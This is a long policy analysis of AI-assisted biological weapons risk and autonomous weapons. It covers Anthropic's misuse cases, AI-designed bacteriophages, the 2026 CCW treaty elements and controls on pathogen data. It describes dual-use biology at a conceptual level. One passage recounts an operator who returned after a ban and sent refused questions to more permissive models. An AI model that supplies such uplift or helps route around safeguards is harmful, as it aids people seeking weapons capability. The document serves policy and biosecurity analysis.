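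In September Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its models for work that could support a biological weapon. As far as the company knew, no other firm had published anything similar. One case began when its filters blocked help with a grant application. The applicants planned to make chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease, more transmissible and better at escaping immunity, and to do the work at a military research institute. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The other three involved relatives of the smallpox virus, animal venoms and the redesign of toxins.

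These cases are limited evidence of risk. All the users were working scientists, Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm, and such research can also lead to vaccines and medicines. The bird flu researcher could use only the company's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check its judgements because it withheld the names of the countries and institutions. The company also has an interest in the subject, since its chief executive is campaigning for a ban on AI bioweapons.

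Still, the cases show that trained scientists, some at state-linked institutes, want these models enough to hide their location. In the chikungunya case, they reached Claude through another company's platform. Anthropic banned the operator, who returned within days and then sent the questions Claude would refuse to competitors' more permissive models. One developer's safeguards are of limited use when another developer's model will answer, which is a practical argument for common rules. The people involved are also quite different from the lone amateur who features in most public discussion. Anthropic cites the 2026 threat assessment in which American intelligence agencies judge that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. AI could save time for the experts such programmes already employ.

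### Viruses designed by AI

In the most striking laboratory result of the past two years, a team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Their preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, appeared on 17 September 2025. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* noted that it had not yet been peer reviewed. The journal *Science* published the reviewed version on 6 August 2026.

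In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) adapted two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, that had been trained on the DNA of millions of genomes. They used a natural phage with only 11 genes as a template and generated thousands of new genomes. After discarding most of them by computer, they had nearly 300 made as physical DNA and tested them on bacteria. Sixteen worked. A mixture of the new phages overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage, while a comparable mixture of natural phages did not.

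The AI's contribution to this success is less certain. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, praised the laboratory work but objected that the team had not compared the models with explicit baselines. The journal version includes a comparison with a mixture of natural phages, which is useful for evaluating treatments but does not show whether a simpler way of altering the template would have produced as many working viruses.

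Biologists draw different conclusions from the sixteen phages. Coller, a professor of RNA biology at Johns Hopkins University, writes that it would not be terribly difficult for someone with a properly trained model to design a virus that gravely endangers people. He offers no experimental support, and he makes the claim while arguing for a large public programme of vaccines and other countermeasures. Brian Hie, the senior author of the phage study, accepts in Stanford's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) that someone could misuse a modified version of Evo 2, but he thinks existing pathogens are the greater risk because they are easier to obtain and produce. Hie also has an interest, since he released Evo 2 for anyone to download.

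A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks takes a position between them. He points out that every working phage was at least 92% identical to a natural one, so the models varied a known virus rather than inventing a new kind. The team had also removed from the training data any viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, and turning the designs into viruses still took a great deal of manual work. He argues that, for now, releasing an AI-designed virus requires a trained technician and materials, above all synthetic DNA.

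More sceptical biologists believe that AI will add nothing to what the best human experts can do, and that production requires more expertise than malicious groups can assemble. According to the same article, Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who have both worked on designing viruses, are among those who dismiss the danger. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives the sceptics some support. In the early 1990s the cult had money, laboratories and university-trained scientists, but failed in its attempts to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin.

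However, the failure of Aum Shinrikyo is a better guide to agents that do not spread from person to person. An attacker who uses anthrax must deliver it to every victim, whereas a contagious virus spreads by itself, so delivery is a much lower barrier. Producing the virus is still hard for most people, but the bioengineer estimates that tens of thousands of workers have the necessary skills, and he grew live poliovirus as a 19-year-old intern. AI has reduced the amount of trial and error for such people. He says that in a related task, designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, the success rate rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025. If that continues, a smaller team could do work that now needs a large one.

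The evidence on biology therefore gives more reason to worry about small groups of trained people than about amateurs. It also gives reason to worry about specialised design models, which a pause on frontier training might not cover.

### Autonomy on the battlefield

Reports about "AI weapons" often mix up three functions. AI can recommend targets and leave people to decide whether to attack them. It can guide a drone during the last seconds of its flight towards a target that a person has chosen. It can also select and attack a target without a person approving the attack, and only this third function makes a weapon autonomous. There is plenty of evidence for the first two functions, but little evidence that machines have selected and killed people on their own.

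On present evidence, the use of AI in the 2026 fighting involving Iran falls under recommendation and planning. Stop Killer Robots' campaign brief *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) links American military AI in Iran to serious harm to civilians, citing a March Bloomberg report about the use of AI to speed up operations. The brief gives no casualty figure and does not claim that autonomous weapons took part, though the campaign would have good reason to say so if it had evidence. It puts Israel's operations in Gaza in the same category.

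People using such systems can approve strikes with very little review. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The reporting relied on six anonymous intelligence officers, and the Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. If the account is right, a rule that only requires human approval of each attack would have permitted the practice.

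Software guidance in the last seconds of a drone's flight is common in Ukraine, where jamming often breaks the radio link near the target. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and the software then keeps the drone on course. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated that such software raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her wartime estimate did not come from a controlled comparison, and pilots may have used the better drones against easier targets. It does explain why armies want the technology, but it isn't evidence about machines choosing whom to attack, because the pilot chose the target.

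The best-known claim that a weapon selected its own targets comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used armed drones and autonomous weapons in 2020 to pursue retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not show that a Kargu-2 had struck anyone in that mode, and it gave no death toll for the weapon. The manufacturer later said that an operator must approve every attack. On this evidence, an army probably had the capability in 2020, but its use is unproven.

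Claims about Ukraine are also poorly documented. Stop Killer Robots writes that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons there, citing a December 2025 magazine article. The August 2026 drone strike that Kentaro Toyama described to reporters is no better documented.

The evidence of intent is firmer. Anthropic found that a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, had used Claude from May 2026 to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team designed it so that a model on board could select targets, including people, and order the drone to detonate with no human involved. They trained its recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine. Anthropic describes tests in simulation and on real circuit boards, but no strikes, and it could not confirm the team's claim that Russia's Ministry of Defence had given it money. Diplomats usually discuss such weapons as products of large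 arms companies, but here a small team tried to build one.

Better reporting may not settle such questions. The same drone can follow a pilot's choice of target in one software mode and choose its own in another, and the wreckage after a strike seldom reveals which mode was on. The army that fired it may have the only record, and good reasons to exaggerate or conceal the weapon's abilities. We can be confident that the components exist, that jamming gives armies a strong motive to combine them, and that at least one team has tried.

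### Comparing the two dangers

| | Biological weapon made with the help of AI | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | A pandemic that kills tens of millions of people or more | Mass killing with cheap drones, or a war that escalates by mistake; no accepted estimate |
| Likelihood | Low in any one year, and very uncertain | High, if current military trends continue |
| Nearness | AI helps with design now; laboratory help to novices in 2025 was modest at most | At or near use on the battlefield now |
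| Who could cause it | State programmes and small trained groups; novices only if uplift grows | Armies and their suppliers, and increasingly small teams |

In biology, the main concern is the worst case. In a biosecurity strategy published by RAND, Steph Guerra and colleagues (2026) plan for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which killed about 7 million people by confirmed counts. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 50 to 100 million. This shows that a natural pathogen can kill on that scale, but not that a person with an AI model could make one that does.

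The best figures on likelihood are forecasts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong forecasting record. Before they knew the results of the laboratory trial, their median prediction was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. They also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the results. The median estimate was 0.7% if a hypothetical new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without.

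These numbers are opinions, and in the first survey the middle half of them ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold difference. They are still useful for seeing what the argument depends on. A 0.2% annual chance of 100,000 deaths works out at 200 expected deaths a year, fewer than many ordinary hazards cause. A one-in-100,000 annual chance of a pandemic that kills 70 million works out at 700. The case for a biological agreement therefore depends mostly on very rare and very large events, for which forecasters have the least evidence. It also depends on how much of that risk comes from AI, which nobody has measured.

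Few people doubt that armies will use autonomous weapons, but it is unclear how many additional deaths they would cause, because soldiers with ordinary weapons also kill civilians and a more accurate drone might kill fewer. Estimating this would require records of strikes with and without human approval, which no army publishes. Casualty figures therefore add very little to the case for acting now, which rests on the speed of adoption and on the moral objection to machines choosing human targets.

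Partial compliance would also be more useful in a treaty on autonomous weapons than in one on biotechnology. If most armies observed limits on autonomous weapons most of the time, the limits would save lives, and an occasional breach would do damage on the scale of a battle. In biology, a single group outside the agreement could cause all the harm the treaty was meant to prevent, so rules that nearly everyone obeys might prevent nothing unless they also make dangerous work harder for those who don't obey them.

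## Drafting a ban on autonomous weapons

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons can start from a text they have already agreed on. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument. The text is non-binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* explains, and the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to international law. In November the CCW's review conference gave the Group two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

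The adopted report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026), is weaker than earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the late cuts to several states, including Russia and the United States. The table compares the adopted elements, as the Group's chair, Human Rights Watch and Türkiye described them, with the earlier wording. Most of that wording comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated in December.

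| Element | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Kept; the test is what the weapon is capable of |
| Prohibited use | Weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply kept |
| Manufacture and transfer | States would not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply | Dropped |
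| Human control | Human judgement and control, suited to the context, to comply with international law in general | "Control and human judgment", to comply with the laws of war |
| Targets | Military objects only, as a recommendation | Dropped |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account when designing and developing weapons | Dropped |
| Technical standard | Weapons must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Dropped; people must still be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects |
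| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Dropped |
| Legal review | Recommended before deployment | "Must", which Türkiye reads as adding no new duty |
| Responsibility | Humans remain accountable, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine | Measures on responsibility and accountability kept |

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Group's definition covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target by itself. Delegations argued for two years about the word "identify", dropping it in May 2025 and restoring it in December. If a weapon has to perform all three functions to qualify, a state could give a soldier a token part in one of them and claim that the rules don't apply. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, therefore proposes "selects and engages", with selection understood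 to include identification.

Hours before the adoption, in den Bosch said that he understood the definition to depend on what a weapon can do. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that the Group had considered and rejected tests based on a weapon's intended purpose or primary function. On that reading, the definition covers a drone that pilots normally fly by hand if it also has a mode for finding its own targets.

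It is harder to decide how specifically a human must choose the target for a weapon not to count as autonomous. A weapon is autonomous if a commander tells it to attack tanks and it selects which ones, but not if the commander picks out a particular tank. The adopted definition also excludes an attack on a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, such as one particular formation. In the debate that week, Bangladesh asked for "group of specific targets" instead, so that a human would have to determine every member of the group. The chair kept his wording, which lets a commander choose a formation without examining each vehicle in it.

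Ireland saw a loophole here, arguing that an operator's original judgement about the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon flies and the further it travels. Brazil proposed adding a reference to the time and circumstances of the attack. The chair mentioned neither when he explained the final definition, so a weapon might stay outside the rules for hours after a human last looked at its target.

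Delegations also disagreed over the word "lethal". South Korea suggested limiting the definition to weapons that use lethal force, while Panama replied that the laws of war protect civilians from injury and property damage as well as death. Under the compromise, a weapon still meets the definition even if a particular attack only destroys equipment. States could accept a fairly broad definition because meeting it does not make a weapon unlawful.

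### Prohibited weapons and prohibited acts

The December draft would have prohibited using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war. It would also have prohibited attacking civilians with autonomous weapons. These prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. The closest to a new rule is the ban on using an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, because it makes the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks depend on how predictable the weapon is. That rule appears to have stayed in the adopted text, since Türkiye still counted its paragraph among those worded with "must" on the day of adoption.

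The December version of the ban on making and transferring unlawful weapons let states keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. In *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026), observers object that this exception came from the treaty on cluster munitions without that treaty's reporting and transparency duties. On 3 September, In den Bosch deleted the whole paragraph containing the ban. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked diluting states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

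As a result, the elements mainly cover use. A state could build and store a weapon that it would be forbidden to fire, and other states might learn of it only in a war. A treaty meant to stop an arms race needs the missing paragraph more than any other, because an army that has stockpiled a weapon is under great pressure to reinterpret the rules on its use.

Negotiators also narrowed the law that applies. Earlier drafts referred to international law in general, including human rights law. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text covers only the laws of war. Panama had argued, according to a United Nations transcript, that other branches of law also apply in armed conflict. The elements would therefore not cover a police force that used an autonomous weapon against a crowd.

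### The wording of human control

Over 70 states supported a binding standard of human control during the Group's March session, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), but they do not all mean the same thing by "human control."

| Wording | Where it comes from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Campaigners and many states | No agreement on how much control is meaningful |
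| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The chair's December 2025 draft | A state could claim that the context justifies very little of either |
| "Control and human judgment" | The September 2026 text | "Human" describes only the judgment, so a state could argue that automated control is enough |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | American policy | The state that uses the weapon decides what is appropriate |
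| "Good faith human judgement and care" | American proposal, March 2026 | Tests the commander's attitude more than the power to stop the weapon |

Judgement and control are different safeguards. A commander can judge carefully that an attack will be lawful, launch the weapon and then have no way to recall it. An operator with a stop button has control, but may not know enough to decide when to use it. On the last day of talks, Human Rights Watch asked the Group to put "human" before both nouns, but the chair and Türkiye afterwards used the phrase "control and human judgment", which puts it only before "judgment".

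The American delegation refused the term "human control" in March (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Opponents argued that the term does not appear in the existing laws of war. Pakistan answered that states should ask whether a safeguard meets present dangers, not whether its name is old. Russia accepts human control but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon.

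With so many reservations, the phrase alone will settle few disputes, and the practical measures attached to it matter more. The December draft listed limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. It also provided that the weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that someone could deactivate it in time or it would neutralise itself. States had accepted limits on targets, duration and scope in their 2023 report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. A lawyer can check much more easily whether a commander set a time limit than whether the commander's control was "meaningful". If negotiators have to compromise, they should drop the word "meaningful" and keep the measures, preferably with "should" changed to "must".

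### Duties of developers and commanders

The elements put duties on states, which would have to pass them on to arms companies and armies. The December draft recommended that states test a weapon in realistic simulations, review later changes to its targeting functions and train its operators. States would also try to reduce bias in the weapon's data and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) urged making these recommendations mandatory.

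The wording on legal reviews did become stronger. Under the text as it stood by the last day, a state "must" review whether a new weapon would be lawful. But Türkiye stated for the record that this requirement goes no further than each state's existing obligations. Neither Türkiye nor the United States has joined the main treaty requiring such reviews, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, although the American military conducts reviews under its own policy.

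The loss of the technical standard is more serious for developers. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not see its terms as agreed law, but he kept the paragraph and tried to clarify it. By the following night the text no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. These criteria would have given engineers something to measure and purchasing officers a reason to refuse a weapon. An army can claim to understand a weapon's expected effects without publishing, or even knowing, how often it selects the wrong target.

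Commanders would have to operate these weapons within a responsible chain of command. The December draft adds that a human must assess the legal obligations, but this wording obscures a large disagreement about what a machine may do after launch.

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether this kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be struck is one. When a human picks the target, the human can finish all four before launch. When the weapon picks it, the fourth task has to wait until the weapon has found an object. For example, a commander can establish in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the weapon itself must then distinguish a launcher from an ice-cream van.

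The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that humans cannot delegate legal decisions to machines, so anyone activating an autonomous weapon must be satisfied that every strike it could make will be lawful. Sari objects that this requirement, taken literally, would make every autonomous weapon illegal, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. He would let the machine do part of the legal check, with humans still accountable for it.

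Sari's legal argument is the stronger one, because something has to examine the target after launch. But the ICRC's practical limits still make sense. If a weapon attacks only radars of a distinctive military type, for one hour, over a stretch of sea without civilian ships, the machine has little left to decide. A treaty could adopt those limits without first settling whether a machine can make a legal judgement.

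### The ICRC's two tiers and the American objection

The ICRC's 2021 recommendations amount to a two-tier approach in which states would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and limit the targets, duration, area and scale of the rest. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the July draft as a basis for negotiation but proposed two additions.

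One addition would ban developing and using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profiles represent people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines, so military lawyers already know it. The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This would exclude objects such as a civilian bus, which becomes a lawful target while it carries troops. A weapon trained to recognise the bus may strike it after the troops have left and schoolchildren have boarded. No account of the September text reports that states accepted either addition.

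The best argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that a person's legal status can change in a second with little change in their appearance. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is protected, but may still be in uniform and lying beside a rifle. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. It also expects them to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. A clear ban applies before an attack, whereas the general laws of war leave a court to decide afterwards whether a particular strike was unlawful.

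The American case against a treaty is that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, and they remain responsible when they use a machine. On this view, a treaty would either repeat those duties or forbid weapons that could be used lawfully. A single standard of control would also suit very different weapons badly, because a ship under attack from dozens of drones needs to react faster than a munition circling over a city. States that obeyed a strict rule could also lose to enemies that did not.

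This is a strong argument against requiring a human to approve every shot. But a flexible standard sets no minimum, and if each army decides for itself what level of judgement is appropriate, nobody outside can show that the level was too low. *Human Responsibility Retained* sets out the American position sympathetically but cites Israel's Lavender system, with its reported 20-second approvals (see the previous section), as evidence that oversight can become a formality when targets come too fast. It suggests minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions. Those would fit quite easily into a two-tier treaty, so the two sides may be closer on attacks against objects than their slogans make them seem, though they remain far apart on attacks against people.

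Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that they can make war less cruel. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told diplomats in September that such weapons can considerably reduce harm. A machine does not fire out of fear or exhaustion, and it can take risks that a soldier would not take to identify a target. An accurate weapon can also carry a smaller warhead. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects an enemy air-defence radar, breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting.

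But accuracy in hitting a target is different from accuracy in choosing one. The large gains in hit rate that Kateryna Bondar estimated for Ukrainian drones came from software that followed a target the pilot had already picked. The Harpy recognises a radar signal but cannot detect from that signal whether families live beside the radar. Sari notes wide agreement that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The argument from precision therefore supports guidance software and some weapons against distinctive military objects, all of which the ICRC's version would allow. It would support weapons that select human targets only if tests showed that the weapons recognised surrender and injury better than soldiers do. Even then, it would not answer the moral objection to a machine making the choice.

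### Three weapons under the draft rules

The table applies two sets of rules to three weapons. The first set is the September elements, treated as if states had made them binding, and the second is the ICRC's stricter version. The jammed drone has two rows because the result depends on who chose the target.

| Weapon | September 2026 elements | ICRC version |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic missile defence | Limited | Limited |
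| Jammed drone that continues towards the vehicle its pilot chose | Permitted under the general laws of war | Permitted under the general laws of war |
| Jammed drone that finds a new target | Limited | Limited, and only against objects that are military by nature |
| Swarm that hunts people by sensor profile | No specific ban; unlawful if it cannot comply with the laws of war | Banned |

A ship's missile defence system tracks incoming missiles by radar and, in automatic mode, fires without waiting for the crew. It meets the definition because the Group rejected a test based on purpose and so left no exemption for defence. Neither version bans it, because the missiles it targets are military by nature and the crew can choose which sector to defend, watch the system and switch it off. Türkiye also stated for the record that the rule against a weapon changing its own mission does not prevent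 autonomous self-protection, and no other delegation spoke against this.

The doubt concerns mistakes like the one in 2003, when an American Patriot air-defence battery near the Iraqi border classified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. A rule that permits firing only at missiles does little to help if the system misidentifies an aircraft as one. The deleted reliability standard would have addressed such errors directly. Without it, a lawyer has to rely on the general duty to take precautions.

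Suppose a pilot marks a truck, an enemy jams the radio link, and the drone's software follows the truck until impact. Because a human chose the specific target, the drone appears to fall outside the definition, so the general laws of war apply but the special limits do not. If the truck's crew surrenders in the last ten seconds, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. The elements do not specify how long a drone may continue without contact.

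The wording is also unclear about drones that can both follow a marked target and search for one. Such a drone seems always to be an autonomous weapon under the chair's capability test, but the exception for targets chosen by people seems to exclude it when it is following a marked target. A treaty should state whether the exception applies to the weapon or to each use of it.

If the drone loses the truck and picks another vehicle, it has selected the target itself, so the limits apply. Under the ICRC's version, the new target could be a tank but not a civilian pickup that soldiers had borrowed. Jamming would prevent anyone from deactivating the drone remotely, so it would need to neutralise itself if it found no lawful target within a set time. The December draft allowed either deactivation by a person or self-neutralisation.

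**The swarm.** The drones in this swarm search an area and attack anyone who matches a target profile, which Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines as the set of conditions under which a weapon will apply force. The profile might combine body heat, human movement and the outline of a rifle. The swarm clearly meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC's wording would ban it even in an area with no civilians.

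Whether the September elements would ban the swarm is open to dispute. An opponent would say that nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of a swarm that cannot recognise surrender. The army using it would reply that civilians had left, the area was small and the attack lasted ten minutes. That army would make the first legal assessment, probably in secret. The December recommendation to attack only military objects would have counted against the swarm, but negotiators had removed it by July.

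The ICRC's wording also has gaps. It bans developing and using these weapons but does not mention selling them. A manufacturer might claim that its drones attack rifles or mobile phones rather than people, although the phrase "otherwise represents" a person seems meant to cover such drones. It is also unclear whether a motorcycle counts as a vehicle or a person, since it can hardly be targeted separately from its rider. Negotiators could settle such cases by agreeing on a list of examples.

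### Limits that already operate

In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023 (cited in Sari 2026, *Target Selection by AWS*). The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing and legal review. *Human Responsibility Retained* still described it as the foundation of American policy in May 2026.

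The directive bans no class of autonomous weapon, though people often describe it as a ban on weapons without a human in the loop. It requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The review exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships, as well as "semi-autonomous" weapons, such as a drone that attacks only targets its operator selected. The swarm would need approval, but the officials could approve it if they were satisfied that commanders could use it lawfully. The directive creates real internal checks, and similar testing rules would strengthen a treaty. But it is department policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other country.

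AI companies can also refuse to take part. Anthropic's terms forbid using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed the company to accept "any lawful use" instead. Amodei refused, arguing that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, as Varella relates, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

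OpenAI's reported contract forbids using its system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This may exclude very little, because the department's directive requires human judgement rather than human control. American diplomats rejected the term "human control" in Geneva days later. If the reported wording is accurate, the department can also change the limit by changing its policy.

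The dispute shows the limits of a company's refusal. Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier, and according to Varella, the military kept using Claude in the war on Iran while it prepared to phase the model out. Amodei's objection was also about the reliability of current models, so more reliable ones could remove it. And a refusal binds only customers who obey it. The Russian team described earlier used Claude to write software that would run on the drones themselves, where Anthropic could not see it or switch it off.

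## Restricting biological AI models and high-risk research

The BWC already forbids states to make any biological weapon that AI might help them design. Its first article covers all biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. It allows a laboratory to keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government could not plausibly justify growing tonnes of it. The test applies to a virus designed by an AI model just as it does to a natural one.

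### What an AI-specific ban would add

In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures to strengthen the convention must cover AI-enabled risks. The most useful addition would be duties on AI developers. The convention binds states, and its prohibitions depend on the purpose of the conduct, so a company that means no harm does not breach it by publishing a model that can design dangerous viruses. A new agreement could oblige governments to make such companies test their models, control who uses them and report misuse.

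Design work is a less certain gap. The BWC bans developing biological weapons as well as possessing them, but a genome stored on a computer is neither an agent nor a means of delivery. A state that used AI to design a weapon would arguably have begun to develop it, but the convention does not define when development starts, so the state could argue that the work was research. Negotiators could close the gap by adding a sentence that defines design for a hostile purpose as development. This would not burden honest scientists, though investigators would still have to prove the purpose.

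An agreement could also strengthen criminal law against individuals. In the United States, anyone who develops a biological agent for use as a weapon, or attempts or conspires to do so, already faces up to life in prison. Security Council resolution 1540 requires other states to have similar laws, but courts may differ on whether a file of designs amounts to an attempt. A common definition of the offence, with a duty to prosecute or extradite suspects, would let police act before anyone built a weapon. It would do little about a government's own weapons scientists, because prosecutors in their country are unlikely to charge them.

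These legal additions mostly deal with people who already intend harm. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict the data used to train models, the release of the models, or the laboratory work that turns a design into an organism.

### Training data

A developer can make a model less capable of working with dangerous viruses by leaving them out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models behind the AI-designed phages, voluntarily excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 then did poorly on tests that involved predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, also removed viral proteins from the training data for its openly released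 version.

Nobody trained an otherwise identical version of Evo 2 on the full data, so it is hard to tell how much of its weakness came from the exclusion. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison for ESM-2, a family of protein models. The researchers trained models from scratch with and without viral proteins in the data, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They then had the models rank mutations by their predicted effect on a protein and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements.

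In the largest model, leaving viral proteins out of the training data lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but made almost no difference across 186 sets of non-viral measurements. The effect grew with model size. Moving from the smallest model to the largest raised the viral score by 0.196 when the training data included viruses and by only 0.071 when they did not, while the non-viral score rose by about 0.23 either way.

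This is good evidence that exclusion can be selective, and that it may matter more as models grow. But most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and in the largest model this was the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss on this test. Later training can restore nearly all of the lost performance, so exclusion is not a lasting safeguard. It also makes the model less useful to virologists and vaccine designers, who need it to perform well on exactly the viruses that the developer excluded.

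Excluding data also leaves them on public servers for the next developer. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose to control the most worrying data before developers obtain them. Their framework sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from them.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a log of who uses the data |
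| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing system |
| 4 | Data on variants with such traits enhanced, for families that could cause human pandemics | Advance screening, inside a secure computing system |

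Bloomfield and colleagues rank laboratory measurements above genetic sequences because they think a genome alone reveals too little about how a virus behaves. Scientists would run their programs inside the secure systems that hold the data, and only checked results would leave. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records in England and the United States, but not yet for large AI training runs.

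Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the US classification rules. Scientists would classify a project before collecting data, and a committee would check the classification within a guaranteed time. Anyone who disagreed could appeal. The rules would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants.

Unlike limits on computing, the proposal would leave a regulator with relatively few producers to supervise, because measuring how viruses behave takes expensive laboratories and skilled staff. Drug companies also already keep much of their data private. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Steph Guerra of RAND says that openly available tools and data, including those from universities, concern her more.

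For legitimate science, the main drawbacks are expense and delay. Secure systems with enough computing power for AI are expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one that small laboratories could use. Delay could be more harmful in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the problem in its title. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and companies were designing vaccines from it within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but in the first days nobody may know that an outbreak is significant. An exception that began automatically when a health ministry reported an unexplained cluster of cases would be safer than one that required the board to meet first.

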